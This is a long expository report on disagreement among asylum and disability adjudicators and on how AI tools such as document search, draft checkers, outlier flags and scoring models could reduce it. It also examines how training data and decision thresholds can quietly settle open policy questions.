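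Asylum appeals have a similar limitation. *The Toll Paid When Adjudicators Err* (2024) compared the federal appeals courts circuit by circuit and found deep disagreement about how closely to review each of the five core elements of the refugee definition. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court has since made clear in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* that these courts have a limited role in overseeing asylum decisions. *Unanimous SCOTUS Opinion Streamlines Review of Asylum Decisions*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, reports that the immigration judge in that case found no past persecution because the father had submitted no medical or psychological evaluation of the harm. If the judge had accepted the father's testimony without an evaluation, that decision might also have survived deferential review.

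### Five open questions

Asylum law leaves a lot for judges to decide. *Explaining the Divergence in Asylum Grant Rates among Immigration Judges* (Keith, Holmes and Miller, 2013) describes both the facts and the law as vague, leaving judges to define terms such as "persecution" case by case, with limited help from precedent. *Uniformity and Integrity in Immigration Law* (2014) counts at least eight concepts in the refugee definition whose meanings are far from clear. Disability law has a more detailed procedure but leaves comparable gaps. Five questions account for many of the disputes in the two systems.

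**How likely must persecution be?** The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), borrowed an example from a treatise on refugee law. In a country where every tenth adult man is killed or sent to a remote labour camp, anyone who escapes has a well-founded fear of returning. The Court added that a 10% chance of being shot or tortured does not rule out such a fear. But it set no minimum, and said that "well-founded fear" could be given concrete meaning only case by case. Suppose a party activist's colleagues go to prison at a rate of 4% a year. One judge may think 4% is too low, while another may point out that the risk over ten years is about 34%. The Court's example doesn't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't specify a period.

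**How much doubt should an adjudicator tolerate about the applicant's story?** Suppose an applicant has no documents and gets one date wrong, but otherwise gives a coherent account. In Forced Migration Review's *The failures of a 'model' system*, Hilary Evans Cameron, a legal scholar who represented refugee claimants for a decade, explains how Canada's procedure can lead adjudicators to ignore their doubt. They first decide which allegations are probably true, then assess the risk as if those allegations were certain and the rest false. If the applicant's story has a 45% chance of being true, and a true story would mean a 60% chance of persecution, the overall risk is at least 27%. Yet the claim fails because the story is "probably" false. If those chances were 55% and 12%, the overall risk could be as low as 7%, but the claim might succeed.

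The American asylum statute protects members of a "particular social group" but doesn't define the term. If a gang threatens to kill a girl because her father testified against it, one judge may treat her family as a particular social group. Even if everything she says is true, another judge may reject her claim on the grounds that an ordinary family doesn't count unless the surrounding society sees it as distinct, and that she is simply a victim of crime.

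Social Security's rules don't say how much each kind of evidence about a claimant's pain should count. They require a medical condition that could reasonably produce the pain. The adjudicator then judges how intense and persistent the pain is from evidence such as daily activities and treatment, and may not reject the claimant's account solely because test results fail to confirm it. If a woman with a damaged disc says she can sit for only twenty minutes but drives her children to school and has declined surgery, one judge may see a contradiction, while another may think a short drive and a fear of surgery are compatible with disabling pain.

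**Which mistake is worse?** An adjudicator in doubt risks either refusing a refugee or protecting someone who doesn't need it. In the Kaldor Centre's *5 questions hilary evans cameron* (2019), an interview, Evans Cameron argues that nobody can be neutral between these mistakes, because any rule about how sure to be makes one of them more likely. A little algebra shows how much turns on the choice. If *p* is the probability that a claim is valid, refusing it has an expected cost of *p* times the harm of a wrongful refusal, and granting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrongful grant. Someone who wants to minimise the expected harm should grant the claim when:

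*p* > harm of a wrongful grant ÷ (harm of a wrongful grant + harm of a wrongful refusal)

An adjudicator who thinks a wrongful grant is as bad as a wrongful refusal should grant a claim only if more than 50% sure it is valid. One who thinks a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad should grant at anything above 10%, so the two could agree about every fact in the file and still reach opposite results.

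Evans Cameron wants the law to make this choice, as it does in criminal trials by placing a heavy burden of proof on the prosecution. In Canada, some federal judges worry more about returning refugees to persecution, and others about giving people a benefit they don't deserve. Their judgments have produced two parallel bodies of case law, and an adjudicator can pick either in any case. This freedom makes inconsistent results unsurprising and exposes adjudicators to political pressure. In a separate paper on former Canadian immigration minister Jason Kenney's reforms, Evans Cameron describes how events can make one kind of harm more vivid to adjudicators and so change which mistake they try to avoid.

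But Evans Cameron would not call this last question fully open. She reads the Refugee Convention, the 1951 treaty behind most countries' asylum law, as implying that doubt should favour the claimant. On that reading, a Canadian adjudicator who resolves doubt against the claimant is making a mistake, even with a line of federal judgments in support. People can disagree about whether the law leaves a question open, so any list of open questions can be disputed.

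### Sorting the cases that split

An agency that has run a noise audit can still make progress by looking at why its adjudicators disagreed. If they disagreed on 25% of 400 files, it will have 100 split cases. For each one, it could send each reader the other's written reasons and ask whether they want to change their answer. The readers should reply separately and in writing before they discuss the case, or the junior one may simply defer to the senior one. Sometimes a reader will admit a mistake, such as missing a medical report or applying a test that a court has rejected. If both readers stand by their answers, have read the same evidence and can point to legal authority, the case may be one the law leaves open.

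Credibility disputes often combine a factual mistake with an open question. Evans Cameron analysed 300 Canadian asylum rejections and found that in nearly two-thirds of those where the adjudicator thought the claimant was lying, this was at least partly because the claimant's response to danger seemed too unreasonable to believe. Adjudicators also tend to assume that people remember real events clearly and consistently, but decades of psychology research contradict this. People who judge honesty from signs such as fidgeting or hesitation, including experienced detectives, do only slightly better than chance. An adjudicator who rejects a claim because the claimant looked away has therefore relied on a bad test, but removing bad tests still leaves open how sure adjudicators should be about a claimant's honesty.

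This procedure won't reveal a mistake that both readers make, and its result depends on what the agency accepts as legal authority. But it gives the agency a list of specific questions on which its adjudicators differ, which is more useful than an estimated percentage. If an AI tool later reduces disagreement, the agency can check whether it did so in cases where someone had missed a document or in cases where adjudicators had answered an open question differently.

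### Should an agency tolerate the disagreement that remains?

The main disagreement is about stable differences between judges on questions the law leaves open, since almost nobody defends mistakes or decisions that depend on the judge's mood.

The case against tolerating differences between judges that the law permits starts from equal treatment. Robert Jackson, a former attorney general whom Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote, told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend largely on the judge's personality. Suppose two brothers flee the same village after the same threats, and one judge grants the first asylum while another orders the second deported. If the law permits either result, neither judge has made a mistake, and the only reason anyone can give the second brother for his deportation is that he had a different judge. Lotteries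 can be a fair way to share out something scarce, such as donated organs, but granting asylum to one brother doesn't prevent granting it to the other.

Peters argues in *Foolish Consistency* (1996) that consistency has no moral value of its own. The argument is about courts that follow their own past decisions, but it also applies to asylum. If the second brother is a refugee, the injustice is that a judge sent him back to danger, and it would be just as great if his brother had also lost. The near-uniform denials in today's immigration courts support this point, since a refugee whom the courts wrongly deny is no better off when others are denied too. Peters's argument is weaker when the law permits either result, because then there is no single correct outcome that the judge failed to reach. The second brother's only remaining complaint is about the lottery, and it still seems fair.

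Legomsky, in *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice* (2007), asks whether consistency is worth what it would take to achieve. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* quotes him as saying that sometimes we have to "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse". Legomsky feared that politicians would respond to the disparities by reining in adjudicators, possibly by firing the outliers, and would further damage their independence, which earlier changes had already weakened. Independent judges make different mistakes, which show up as disagreement. Judges who fear for their jobs may all lean the way their superiors want, and comparing grant rates could then hide the damage by showing a more consistent court.

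The dismissals since 2025 make that fear seem justified, although the administration complained that judges were too lenient, not that they were inconsistent. Denials have risen among the judges who stayed, as we would expect if they felt pressure, though changes in the law and in the cases explain some of the increase.

There is less evidence that the variation before 2025 came from independent judgment. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) found that partisanship in asylum decisions rose in the early 1990s and levelled off after the turn of the century, so politics was influencing outcomes long before the dismissals. In Canada, Norris found that judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed on 13% of them, so differences in how generous judges choose to be can't account for all the disagreement. Legomsky's argument is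 strongest as an objection to one remedy, the threat of dismissal, and doesn't show that agencies should leave the disagreement alone.

Disability judges offer a partial test of whether decisions can change without mass dismissals. They have stronger job protection than immigration judges, yet the number who allowed more than 70% of claims fell by two-thirds between fiscal 2010 and 2023. The range of allowance rates hardly narrowed, going from 9%–100% to 6%–95%. The main change, fewer generous judges, could mean that the agency corrected many wrong allowances or that the system as a whole became stricter on questions the law leaves open, and the allowance rates are compatible with either explanation.

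A third position is that disagreement helps the law develop. When judges answer a question differently, higher courts can compare the reasoning and see how each answer works in practice before choosing one. *Uniformity and Integrity in Immigration Law* makes a version of this point, and *Cardoza-Fonseca* is a strong example. By 1984 the Board was treating a well-founded fear and a probability of persecution as the same thing. Several appeals courts disagreed, one did not, and the Supreme Court took the case to resolve the conflict. If every court had followed the Board, its stricter test might have survived.

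Appeals can also expose problems that no single case would reveal. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* describes how federal judges who see large numbers of disability and immigration appeals identify recurring failures and press agencies to fix them. But people can learn from disagreements between judges only when the judges give reasons and someone reviews them. That happens when appeals courts publish conflicting opinions about what a statute means. It happens much less when one immigration judge believes an applicant whom a colleague would not have believed, because each judge records a finding of fact that higher courts will rarely overturn. Sixteen years after *Cardoza-Fonseca*, judges in the New York court were still granting anywhere from 2% to 89% of Chinese claims, and had not passed on to one another whatever they had learned about how much doubt to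 tolerate.

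## Choosing the model's job in the decision

If two adjudicators disagree because one overlooked a medical report, software that finds the report may be enough to resolve the disagreement. But if they disagree about how much doubt to tolerate, a model can make them agree only by pushing at least one of them towards a different answer. An agency therefore has to choose how much influence a model should have on the decision. The table lists possible jobs for the model, from least to most influential.

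| Job | Disagreement it could reduce | Open policy question it could touch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | One adjudicator missed evidence that another saw | Which kinds of evidence about pain or danger count most |
| Summarising evidence | Adjudicators noticed different parts of a long file | How much doubt to tolerate, through the wording of discrepancies |
| Checking a draft for legal defects | One adjudicator skipped a required step or finding | How fully to explain the rejection of someone's account |
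| Flagging outliers for review | Unusual results, whether from carelessness, mood or a minority view | Any question on which most adjudicators lean one way |
| Scoring or recommending | Differences in severity, as well as mistakes | Which mistake is worse, through the decision threshold |
| Deciding | All disagreement between adjudicators | All of them |

The order is rough, because a summary that omits the decisive fact can affect a case more than a score the adjudicator ignores.

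### Finding and summarising evidence

Hearing-office staff told the Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General that some disability files contain thousands of records. Two examiners with a few hours each for such a file won't read the same pages. The SSA has a search tool for this problem called IMAGEN. It analyses the clinical text in applicants' health records and organises the visits, reports and lab results so that adjudicators can find what is relevant to the claim, according to *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, a page from ACT-IAC, an association of government and industry technologists.

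The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology upgrades, has committed almost $2 million to IMAGEN and related case-processing systems since October 2024. Its *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists the project as active and describes expected benefits, such as more accurate decisions and thousands of staff hours saved. No published figures show whether examiners who use IMAGEN agree with each other more often.

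Even a search tool can favour one side of an open question. The woman with a damaged disc says she can sit for only twenty minutes. If the tool ranks scans and lab results first, the examiner sees an unremarkable scan straight away, while a physiotherapist's note that she had to stand up twice during an appointment stays on page 900. The examiner can still look for the note, but every examiner in the agency starts from the same ranking, which favours test results over the claimant's own account.

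A summary has more influence because people may read it instead of the file. Suppose two adjudicators each have a 20% chance of missing the document that ought to decide a case, and they miss it independently. In 32% of cases, one will see it and the other won't. If both rely entirely on the same summary, that figure drops to zero, whether the summary omits the document 10% of the time or 30%. At 10% they miss the document less often than before, and at 30% they miss it more often, but a study that counts only disagreements would get the same result for both.

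The wording of a summary matters too. "Gave two different dates for the arrest" and "corrected the date of the arrest when asked" can both accurately describe the same interview, but the first makes the applicant sound less reliable. The British Home Office, which has tried AI summaries of asylum interviews, has to choose between such wordings or accept whatever the model produces.

The American immigration courts' published guidance on generative AI concerns what the parties file. In an August 2025 memo, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) did not ban its use or require anyone to disclose it. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *EOIR Policy Memorandum (PM 25-40) on Use of Generative AI* (2025) adds that individual judges or courts may adopt standing orders. Whether an applicant must disclose that a chatbot helped write a declaration can therefore depend on the judge.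 EOIR might later write a regulation, or the Board of Immigration Appeals might set guidelines in a precedent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR Acting Director issues guidance on the use of generative AI* (2025).

### Checking drafts for legal defects

The best documented of these systems is Insight, which the Social Security Administration has used throughout its appeals office since late 2017 and its hearing offices since late 2018. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*. The software extracts the findings and reasoning from the text of a decision, adds records such as the claimant's date of birth, and checks for about 30 kinds of quality problem. For example, it raises an alert if a decision cites a rule for older claimants and the claimant is too young for it. Insight doesn't recommend a remedy, and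 staff see a reminder in the interface that an alert is only a starting point for their own analysis. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists consistency, quality and speed among Insight's purposes in its inventory of AI uses.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) provides some evidence on Insight's effects. The appeals office studied about 50,000 of its own cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case in the decisions they reviewed, compared with 0.7 for analysts who didn't. The appeals judges and officers above them sent back 12.6% of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases. Users were also 4.7 days faster per case.

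These differences are encouraging, but the analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the careful ones may have been more likely to try it. A lower return rate also doesn't necessarily mean better analysis. The people who decided whether to return a case used Insight about a quarter of the time, and two people who see the same alerts tend to find the same faults.

The auditors couldn't determine whether Insight had improved judges' decisions in the hearing offices or reduced the number that the appeals office sent back, because the agency hadn't collected the data. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy as limited. No published study measures whether Insight makes two judges more likely to reach the same result. There is reason to expect a small effect, because a judge can usually clear an alert by adding a paragraph of explanation.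 Two judges with very different allowance rates could both clear every alert without changing an outcome.

Insight can still settle open questions. Suppose judges differ over how much they have to write before rejecting a claimant's account of pain. An alert for inadequate explanation sets one standard for all of them, and someone has to choose it. Experts in the appeals office assembled the policy references behind the alerts, and as of the 2019 audit the agency's policy office hadn't reviewed the alerts. The auditors recommended that it do so, and the agency agreed.

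The rules for using a checker can matter as much as what it checks. In 2018 the hearing offices required their decision writers to run Insight on fully favourable decisions, but not on denials. The agency had just rewritten its template for favourable decisions, which may explain the difference, and it planned to extend the requirement. In the meantime, writers had to check fully favourable decisions but could skip the check for denials, which suggests a slight tendency to treat a wrongful allowance as the worse mistake.

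### Scoring, recommending and deciding

The Social Security Administration has also predicted the outcomes of claims, mostly to decide which to handle first. Its Quick Disability Determinations process uses a model to pick out claims involving impairments that usually qualify, so that those claimants get an answer sooner. In a separate project, the appeals office estimated the chance of an award for claims awaiting a hearing and moved those with the highest chances up the queue. Staff did not show the estimates to adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing them.

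That choice proved wise. Agency officials told Glaze and colleagues that the second model had marked 10% of cases as likely allowances, when the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. An error of that size does little harm when the model only orders a queue, but adjudicators who treated its picks as recommendations could have made three or four times as many awards as usual. Even with a fast track, an examiner who knows why a claim arrived early can infer that it scored high. The published case for both projects is about speed and includes no measurements of consistency.

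A recommendation shown to adjudicators would depend on how bad the agency considers wrongful denials compared with wrongful grants. Suppose a model gives an asylum claim a 30% chance of being valid. The model would recommend denial if the agency set the threshold for granting claims at 50%, but it would recommend a grant if the threshold were 10%. An adjudicator who follows the recommendation adopts the agency's view of how serious each mistake is, perhaps without knowing that the agency had one.

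Nevada has moved close to this in unemployment benefits. In 2024 the state hired Google to build a system that reads the transcript of an appeal hearing and drafts a decision, which a human referee then reviews. The state wanted to clear a backlog, and it seems to have published no measurement of whether referees now agree with one another more often. Referees may find a full draft harder to reject than a score, because signing it is quicker than writing new reasons and other cases are waiting.

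A system that decided claims by itself would remove disagreement between adjudicators. Part of the disability process already works this way without AI. At the last of the five steps, a published table known as the grid determines whether many claimants are found disabled, based on their remaining work capacity, age, education and work history. Two judges who enter the same facts get the same answer, and anyone can read the policy behind it. But judges still have to decide how much work the claimant can do, and they often disagree about that. A model that also judged work capacity would remove this disagreement, but it would also settle how far to believe claimants about their pain.

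### Sending unusual decisions to human review

Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose a way to use predictions without showing them to adjudicators beforehand. A judge decides the case as usual, and a model then helps to choose which decisions deserve a second look:

1. The court trains a model on its own past decisions, using any recorded information that improves the predictions.
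2. It leaves out everything that has no bearing on the merits, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day, how the previous few cases ended and whether the judge's football team won.
3. For each new decision, it takes the difference between the outcome (1 for a grant, 0 for a denial) and the predicted probability of a grant.
4. Human reviewers start with the decisions where this difference is largest.

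Laqueur and Copus call the difference between the model's prediction and the judge's decision the "degree of error" and treat it as an estimate of the share of judges who would have decided the other way. If the model gives an asylum claim a 0.95 chance of success and the judge grants it, the degree of error is 0.05. If the judge denies it, the degree of error is 0.95 and the case goes near the top of the list. As an example, they suggest a cut-off of 0.5 where reviewers consider a case afresh and 0.8 where the law requires them to defer to the first judge.

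Laqueur and Copus count a decision as an error if most judges would consider it one, which is different from saying that it conflicts with the law. They defend relying on the majority with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If eleven judges each have a 60% chance of being right and vote independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judge.

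Reviewing unusual decisions is attractive because it is efficient. Laqueur and Copus imagine three types of case, which judges grant 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. If the types are equally common and the judges decide independently, two judges would disagree on about 29% of cases. If reviewers corrected every unusual result in the first two types, they would change only one decision in fifteen, and disagreement would fall to about 17%. The remaining disagreement would all be in the third type, where neither a grant nor a denial is unusual. Laqueur and Copus say that a court that wants to develop the law might review those cases instead.

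They argue that this use of prediction largely avoids the usual objections to algorithms in law. A model that predicts crime learns from arrests, which depend partly on where the police look, whereas a court's records of its own decisions are complete and accurate. Appeal systems already screen cases without giving each one a full hearing, so using a model does not deprive anyone of a process they had. Courts can publish the model because anyone who games it only gets a second look at a weak case. Humans still make every decision, so retraining the model will update its predictions when their views change.

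The arguments about process and secrecy hold up fairly well if a flag leads only to a second look. Flags could even help people who never appeal a harsh immigration judge's deportation order, if the court reviewed flagged denials without waiting for an appeal.

The claim about accurate records is weaker. Court databases record who won but may not record why. Suppose 100 asylum claims look alike in the data, and the judges deny five because each contains an obviously forged document. Any judge would have denied the same five, so there is no real disagreement, yet each denial scores 0.95. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that much of what judges rely on is hard to measure, and they expect machine learning to handle this better than older statistical methods. But no method can account for a fact that is neither recorded nor correlated with anything recorded.

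A flag also marks the minority view as suspect. If 85% of judges hold that an ordinary family is not a "particular social group", the judges who disagree will be flagged for a position the law may permit. Before the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cardoza-Fonseca*, a judge who applied the correct, easier test of persecution could have looked like an outlier in a court that applied the stricter one. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) criticises the same habit in data labelling for machine learning, where developers treat human disagreement as technical noise when it may carry information.

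In today's immigration courts, the model could flag far more grants than denials. Judges grant 5.5% of claims, so a model that gave every claim a 5.5% chance of success would assign every grant a degree of error of 0.945 and every denial 0.055. A better model would separate strong claims from weak ones, but one trained on current decisions would still put mostly grants at the top of the list. Laqueur and Copus also suggest that courts could charge higher appeal fees as the degree of error falls, to discourage hopeless appeals. In these courts, nearly everyone who loses would face the higher fee.

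If the model flagged only grants, judges would probably notice and have a reason to deny doubtful cases. The next model would be trained on those denials, making the remaining grants look even more unusual. Laqueur and Copus assume instead that judges' decisions will keep evolving unaffected by the model. The danger depends on what else a flag can lead to. Disability judges are supposed to decide free of agency pressure to allow or deny any particular percentage of claims. Immigration judges have watched many of their colleagues lose their jobs, and EOIR's *Ethics and Professionalism Canons for Executive Office for Immigration Review Adjudicators* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that breaches of impartiality may lead to discipline. A supervisor could easily add up a judge's flags and present the total as evidence of bias.

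Some Chinese courts already warn judges about unusual results before a judgment is final. Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar past cases in certain kinds of dispute. Software in some courts also compares a draft judgment with the results of similar cases and alerts the judge, and sometimes the judge's superiors, if the draft differs too much. The judge can then clear the alert by changing the result. Claims that these systems have made judgments more uniform rest mostly on the courts' own accounts.

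Evidence for the American proposal comes from outside asylum and disability cases. Copus's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, demonstrates the prediction method on California parole hearings. Laqueur and Copus report no trial in which a court used the flags, so nobody knows how many flagged decisions reviewers would overturn or how judges would react to them.

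### Reviews and training without a predictive model

An agency can look for outliers with much simpler tools. In 2014 the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 275 allowances by judges who had decided unusually many cases and allowed at least 85% of them in two or more years. Auditors could review 247 of the files and found quality issues in 216, or 87%. That doesn't mean 87% of the claimants should have lost, and without a sample from ordinary judges nobody can say how unusual the figure was. Still, the auditors found many doubtful decisions by selecting judges on just their caseloads and allowance rates.

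The Social Security Administration uses comparisons like this to supervise disability decisions. When a judge's results stand out, its quality staff carry out a focused review, which the agency uses to revise its policies and train judges, according to another audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. The appeals office also replaced its analysts' free-form notes with a structured questionnaire and charted the most common errors by location. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors the office found were inadvertent, and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result. Where the policy itself was unclear, staff proposed clearer wording. This work later made Insight easier to introduce, because staff who already agreed on what a policy meant were more likely to accept an alert based on it.

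GAO estimated that the gap between generous and strict judges on a typical claim shrank by 5 percentage points between fiscal 2007 and 2015. Agency officials credited better training and quality reviews. They may be right, but the agency had never evaluated its five types of review, on which it spent at least $11 million in fiscal 2016. That year it also cut back two of them to free up staff for the backlog.

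By fiscal 2023, none of the 24 most extreme judges of 2010 were still among the 24 most extreme. Many had left or changed their rates by 2016, and others have replaced them at both ends. The number of very generous judges also fell by two-thirds between 2010 and fiscal 2023.

Human reviews can push decisions in one direction, just as flags can. Since fiscal 2011 the agency has checked a random sample of favourable hearing decisions before paying the claimants. In 2014 and 2015 the sample was about 1.6% of those decisions. It makes sense to single out favourable decisions, because claimants appeal only when they lose. But judges who expect this check have a reason to be careful about allowing claims, which may have contributed to the decline in generous judges.

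A predictive model has one advantage over these methods: it can flag individual decisions, including those of a judge whose overall allowance rate looks ordinary. To test whether this is useful, an agency could give reviewers a mix of flagged and randomly chosen decisions, both grants and denials, without saying which were flagged. If the reviewers find serious legal defects in 30% of the flagged decisions and 28% of the others, the flagged decisions are unusual but hardly more likely to be wrong, and the agency would do nearly as well by picking cases at random.

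## Choosing what the model learns from and where it draws the line

Whether a model flags unusual decisions, scores claims or drafts denials, its builders have to give it a training target to copy or follow. The target can be past decisions, labels that experts have put on sample files, or written instructions. Where adjudicators disagree about an open policy question, choosing the target is a policy choice as well as an engineering one, because any target that produces a single answer favors some adjudicators' views over others'.

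### Seven judges and one model

Fischman's imaginary court of seven judges shows how much the choice of target matters. The judges grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. If they all ranked claims in the same order and differed only in how far down the list they granted them, two judges picked at random would disagree on 21% of claims.

Now suppose engineers train a model to copy the majority, granting a claim when at least four of the seven judges would. The four most generous judges all grant the strongest 30% of claims, and no claim below that point gets more than three votes, so the model grants 30%. If every judge follows it, inconsistency falls from 21% to zero. On average, 12.9% of decisions change, with 7.9% going from grant to denial and 5% from denial to grant. The judge who granted 60% changes three decisions in ten, while the judge who granted 30% changes none.

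The votes don't show whether these changes are improvements. If the law requires judges to grant exactly the strongest 30% of claims, the court's error rate falls from 12.9% to zero. If it requires them to grant the strongest 60%, the error rate rises from 27.1% to 30%, even though the judges now agree on every claim.

Next, suppose the two most generous judges leave and two who grant 10% of claims replace them. The fourth-highest grant rate is now 20%, so after retraining the model grants 20%. One claim in ten changes from a grant to a denial, though neither the law nor the remaining judges' views have changed. Without the model, three of the remaining judges would still have granted some of these claims. Turnover on this scale is realistic, since departures over the last two fiscal years equalled about 38% of the American immigration bench.

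Copying the majority is only one possibility. For the original seven judges, other reasonable-sounding rules give very different results.

| The model grants a claim if | Share of claims granted |
|---|---|
| all seven judges would grant it | 10% |
| most recorded decisions on similar claims are grants, and the strictest judge decides five times as many cases as each colleague | 20% |
| at least four of the seven judges would grant it | 30% |
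| it is among the strongest claims, up to the judges' average grant rate | 32.9% |
| at least two of the seven judges would grant it | 50% |

The second row matters because a model usually learns from individual decisions, so judges who decide more cases have more influence on it. If strict judges work faster, the model will be stricter than the typical judge unless its builders correct for this. Any of the five rules would eliminate inconsistency if everyone followed the model, so measuring consistency can't help an agency choose among them.

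### Which decisions, and from which years

American immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 5.5% in June 2026. A model trained on decisions from the first period would probably favour many claims that a model trained on the second would reject. Training only on the latest decisions could help a model reflect changes in the law, but some recent denials were made under the border rule that a federal court has since struck down. The published data don't show which ones, so a model trained on them could keep applying that rule.

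Using a longer period still involves a choice. Raman and colleagues analysed records from 1980 to 2021, in which the yearly grant rate fell to just under 5% around 1990 and averaged about 13% overall. A model trained on all of them would give weight to judges who retired long ago and to the policies of eight presidents. Court records also leave out the affirmative claims that asylum officers granted, because those never reach a judge. Training a model only on court decisions would exclude most of the claims that officers had found convincing.

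*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of learning from precedent. It suggests training a model on case law and checking whether a judge's new decision fits the trend, which would provide "a kind of objective extrapolation of precedent". This could work well where past decisions mostly agree. Where they conflict, the extrapolation is objective only after someone has chosen which decisions to train the model on. Two engineers could extrapolate correctly from different years of decisions and reach opposite results.

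The choice of facts given to the model matters too. Ludwig and Mullainathan, economists who study algorithms in criminal justice, point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that judges use much more information than algorithms receive, and that recorded outcomes often represent judges' goals badly. Suppose a disability database contains each claimant's age, education, diagnosis and test results, but not what the claimant said about pain. Two people with the same damaged disc and otherwise identical records will get the same score, even if one can sit all day and the other can't manage half an hour. The model gives the claimant's own account no weight, although adjudicators disagree about how much weight it deserves.

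Adding a field to the data can also favour one side. If an asylum database counts the discrepancies in each interview but leaves out applicants' explanations for them, the model can learn to hold discrepancies against people but not to excuse them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) treats the lack of readily available training data on highly relevant facts, including morally relevant ones, as a reason to prefer individual judgment.

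### Learning the judge as well as the case

If outcomes depend on the judge, a model trained on outcomes will learn the judges' habits along with the law. Several studies have tried to show how much of what it learns is about the judge. The best-known asylum figure comes from Raman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that two scores explained 58.54% of the variability in decisions. One score measured how often a judge's colleagues decided similar cases the same way. The other measured how often similar cases came out differently under another party's president or in a state that leaned the other way. Raman and colleagues conclude that outcomes depend mostly on politics and the judge rather than the merits.

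The figure doesn't support that conclusion. Raman and colleagues had no data on the merits of the claims, and they calculated both scores from the same decisions they were trying to explain, a problem they acknowledge. Suppose 90% of similar claims failed under a different president. A grant would then get a political score of about 0.9 and a denial about 0.1, so the score almost reveals the decision. The judge score alone predicted 87.0% of decisions correctly, slightly worse than the 87.1% from guessing "denied" every time.

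A more direct French study, Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* (2025), examined appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, an area where the law gives judges few firm rules. Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 judges, and another on 11,975 rulings pooled from many other judges. The models used facts such as what each parent had requested and whether there was a history of abuse. The best single-judge model scored 92.85% on F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The pooled model scored 82.63%, although it had far more data.

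Zambrano's summary says that single-judge models consistently did better than the pooled model, but the detailed results are less consistent. With one of the three methods, four of the 13 single-judge models scored below the pooled model in one run and two did in another. Each single-judge model was tested on only 62 to 165 rulings, all by its own judge, and some judges' cases may be easier to predict. Stronger support comes from Zambrano's report that what a model learned from one judge did not transfer to others.

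Zambrano also describes work on asylum by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, in which the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted outcomes better than credibility findings did. When they limited the data to six judges, three very generous and three very strict, their model's F1 score rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. Credibility could still matter, because a judge's name may predict the result partly by predicting whether the judge will believe the applicant.

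If a model is trained with judges' names, it will tend to recommend a grant to a generous judge and a denial to a strict one on the same facts, so the outcome will still depend on who hears the case. If its builders remove the names, it learns a blend of all the judges' decisions, and the builders still have to choose how much weight each judge gets. Removing the names may not be enough, because a court's location and the hearing date can reveal a good deal about who the judge was.

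### Setting the threshold

A model that produces a score needs a decision threshold, the score above which it recommends a grant. The formula that tells an adjudicator in doubt when to grant a claim also gives this threshold. It divides the harm of a wrong grant by the combined harm of a wrong grant and a wrong denial. If a wrong denial is nine times as bad as a wrong grant, the threshold is 10%. Conversely, a threshold of *t* implies that a wrong denial is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times as bad as a wrong grant, which is about 2.3 times as bad at a threshold of 30% and 19 times as bad at 5%. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 50%, a common default, has treated the two mistakes as equally serious, perhaps without thinking about it.

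The same choice can enter earlier, during training. As Ludwig and Mullainathan explain, a training algorithm needs an exact statement of how bad each wrong prediction is. Engineers also rebalance their data when one outcome is rare, so that the model doesn't simply predict the common one. Zambrano did this because mothers won about two-thirds of the custody rulings. The pooled random-forest model predicted that the mother would win 1,358 of 2,376 test rulings when mothers' wins made up 34% of the rebalanced training data, and 1,497 when they made up 40%.

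For asylum, the effect could be much larger. If judges grant 5.5% of claims and an engineer rebalances the data so that half are grants, a 50% threshold will have roughly the same effect as a 5.5% threshold without rebalancing. This amounts to counting a wrong denial as about 17 times as bad as a wrong grant. Some people would welcome that policy, but they might not expect it to be set in a data-preparation script.

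The formula uses the probability that a claim is *valid*, but a model trained on past decisions estimates the probability that a judge would *grant* it. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being valid. In a court where every judge grants claims above 10%, the model will give it a score close to 100%. In a court where every judge requires more than 50%, the score will be close to zero, and the claim will still fall short if the model's threshold is lowered to 10%. The score therefore already reflects the judges' views about which mistake is worse. Expert labels may come closer to measuring validity, but experts also have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

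In asylum law, readers might also confuse the decision threshold with the risk of persecution, because discussions of a well-founded fear use the figure of 10% too. In those discussions, 10% is the chance that an applicant will be persecuted after going home, whereas the decision threshold is how sure the adjudicator must be that the claim meets the legal test, whatever level of risk that test requires.

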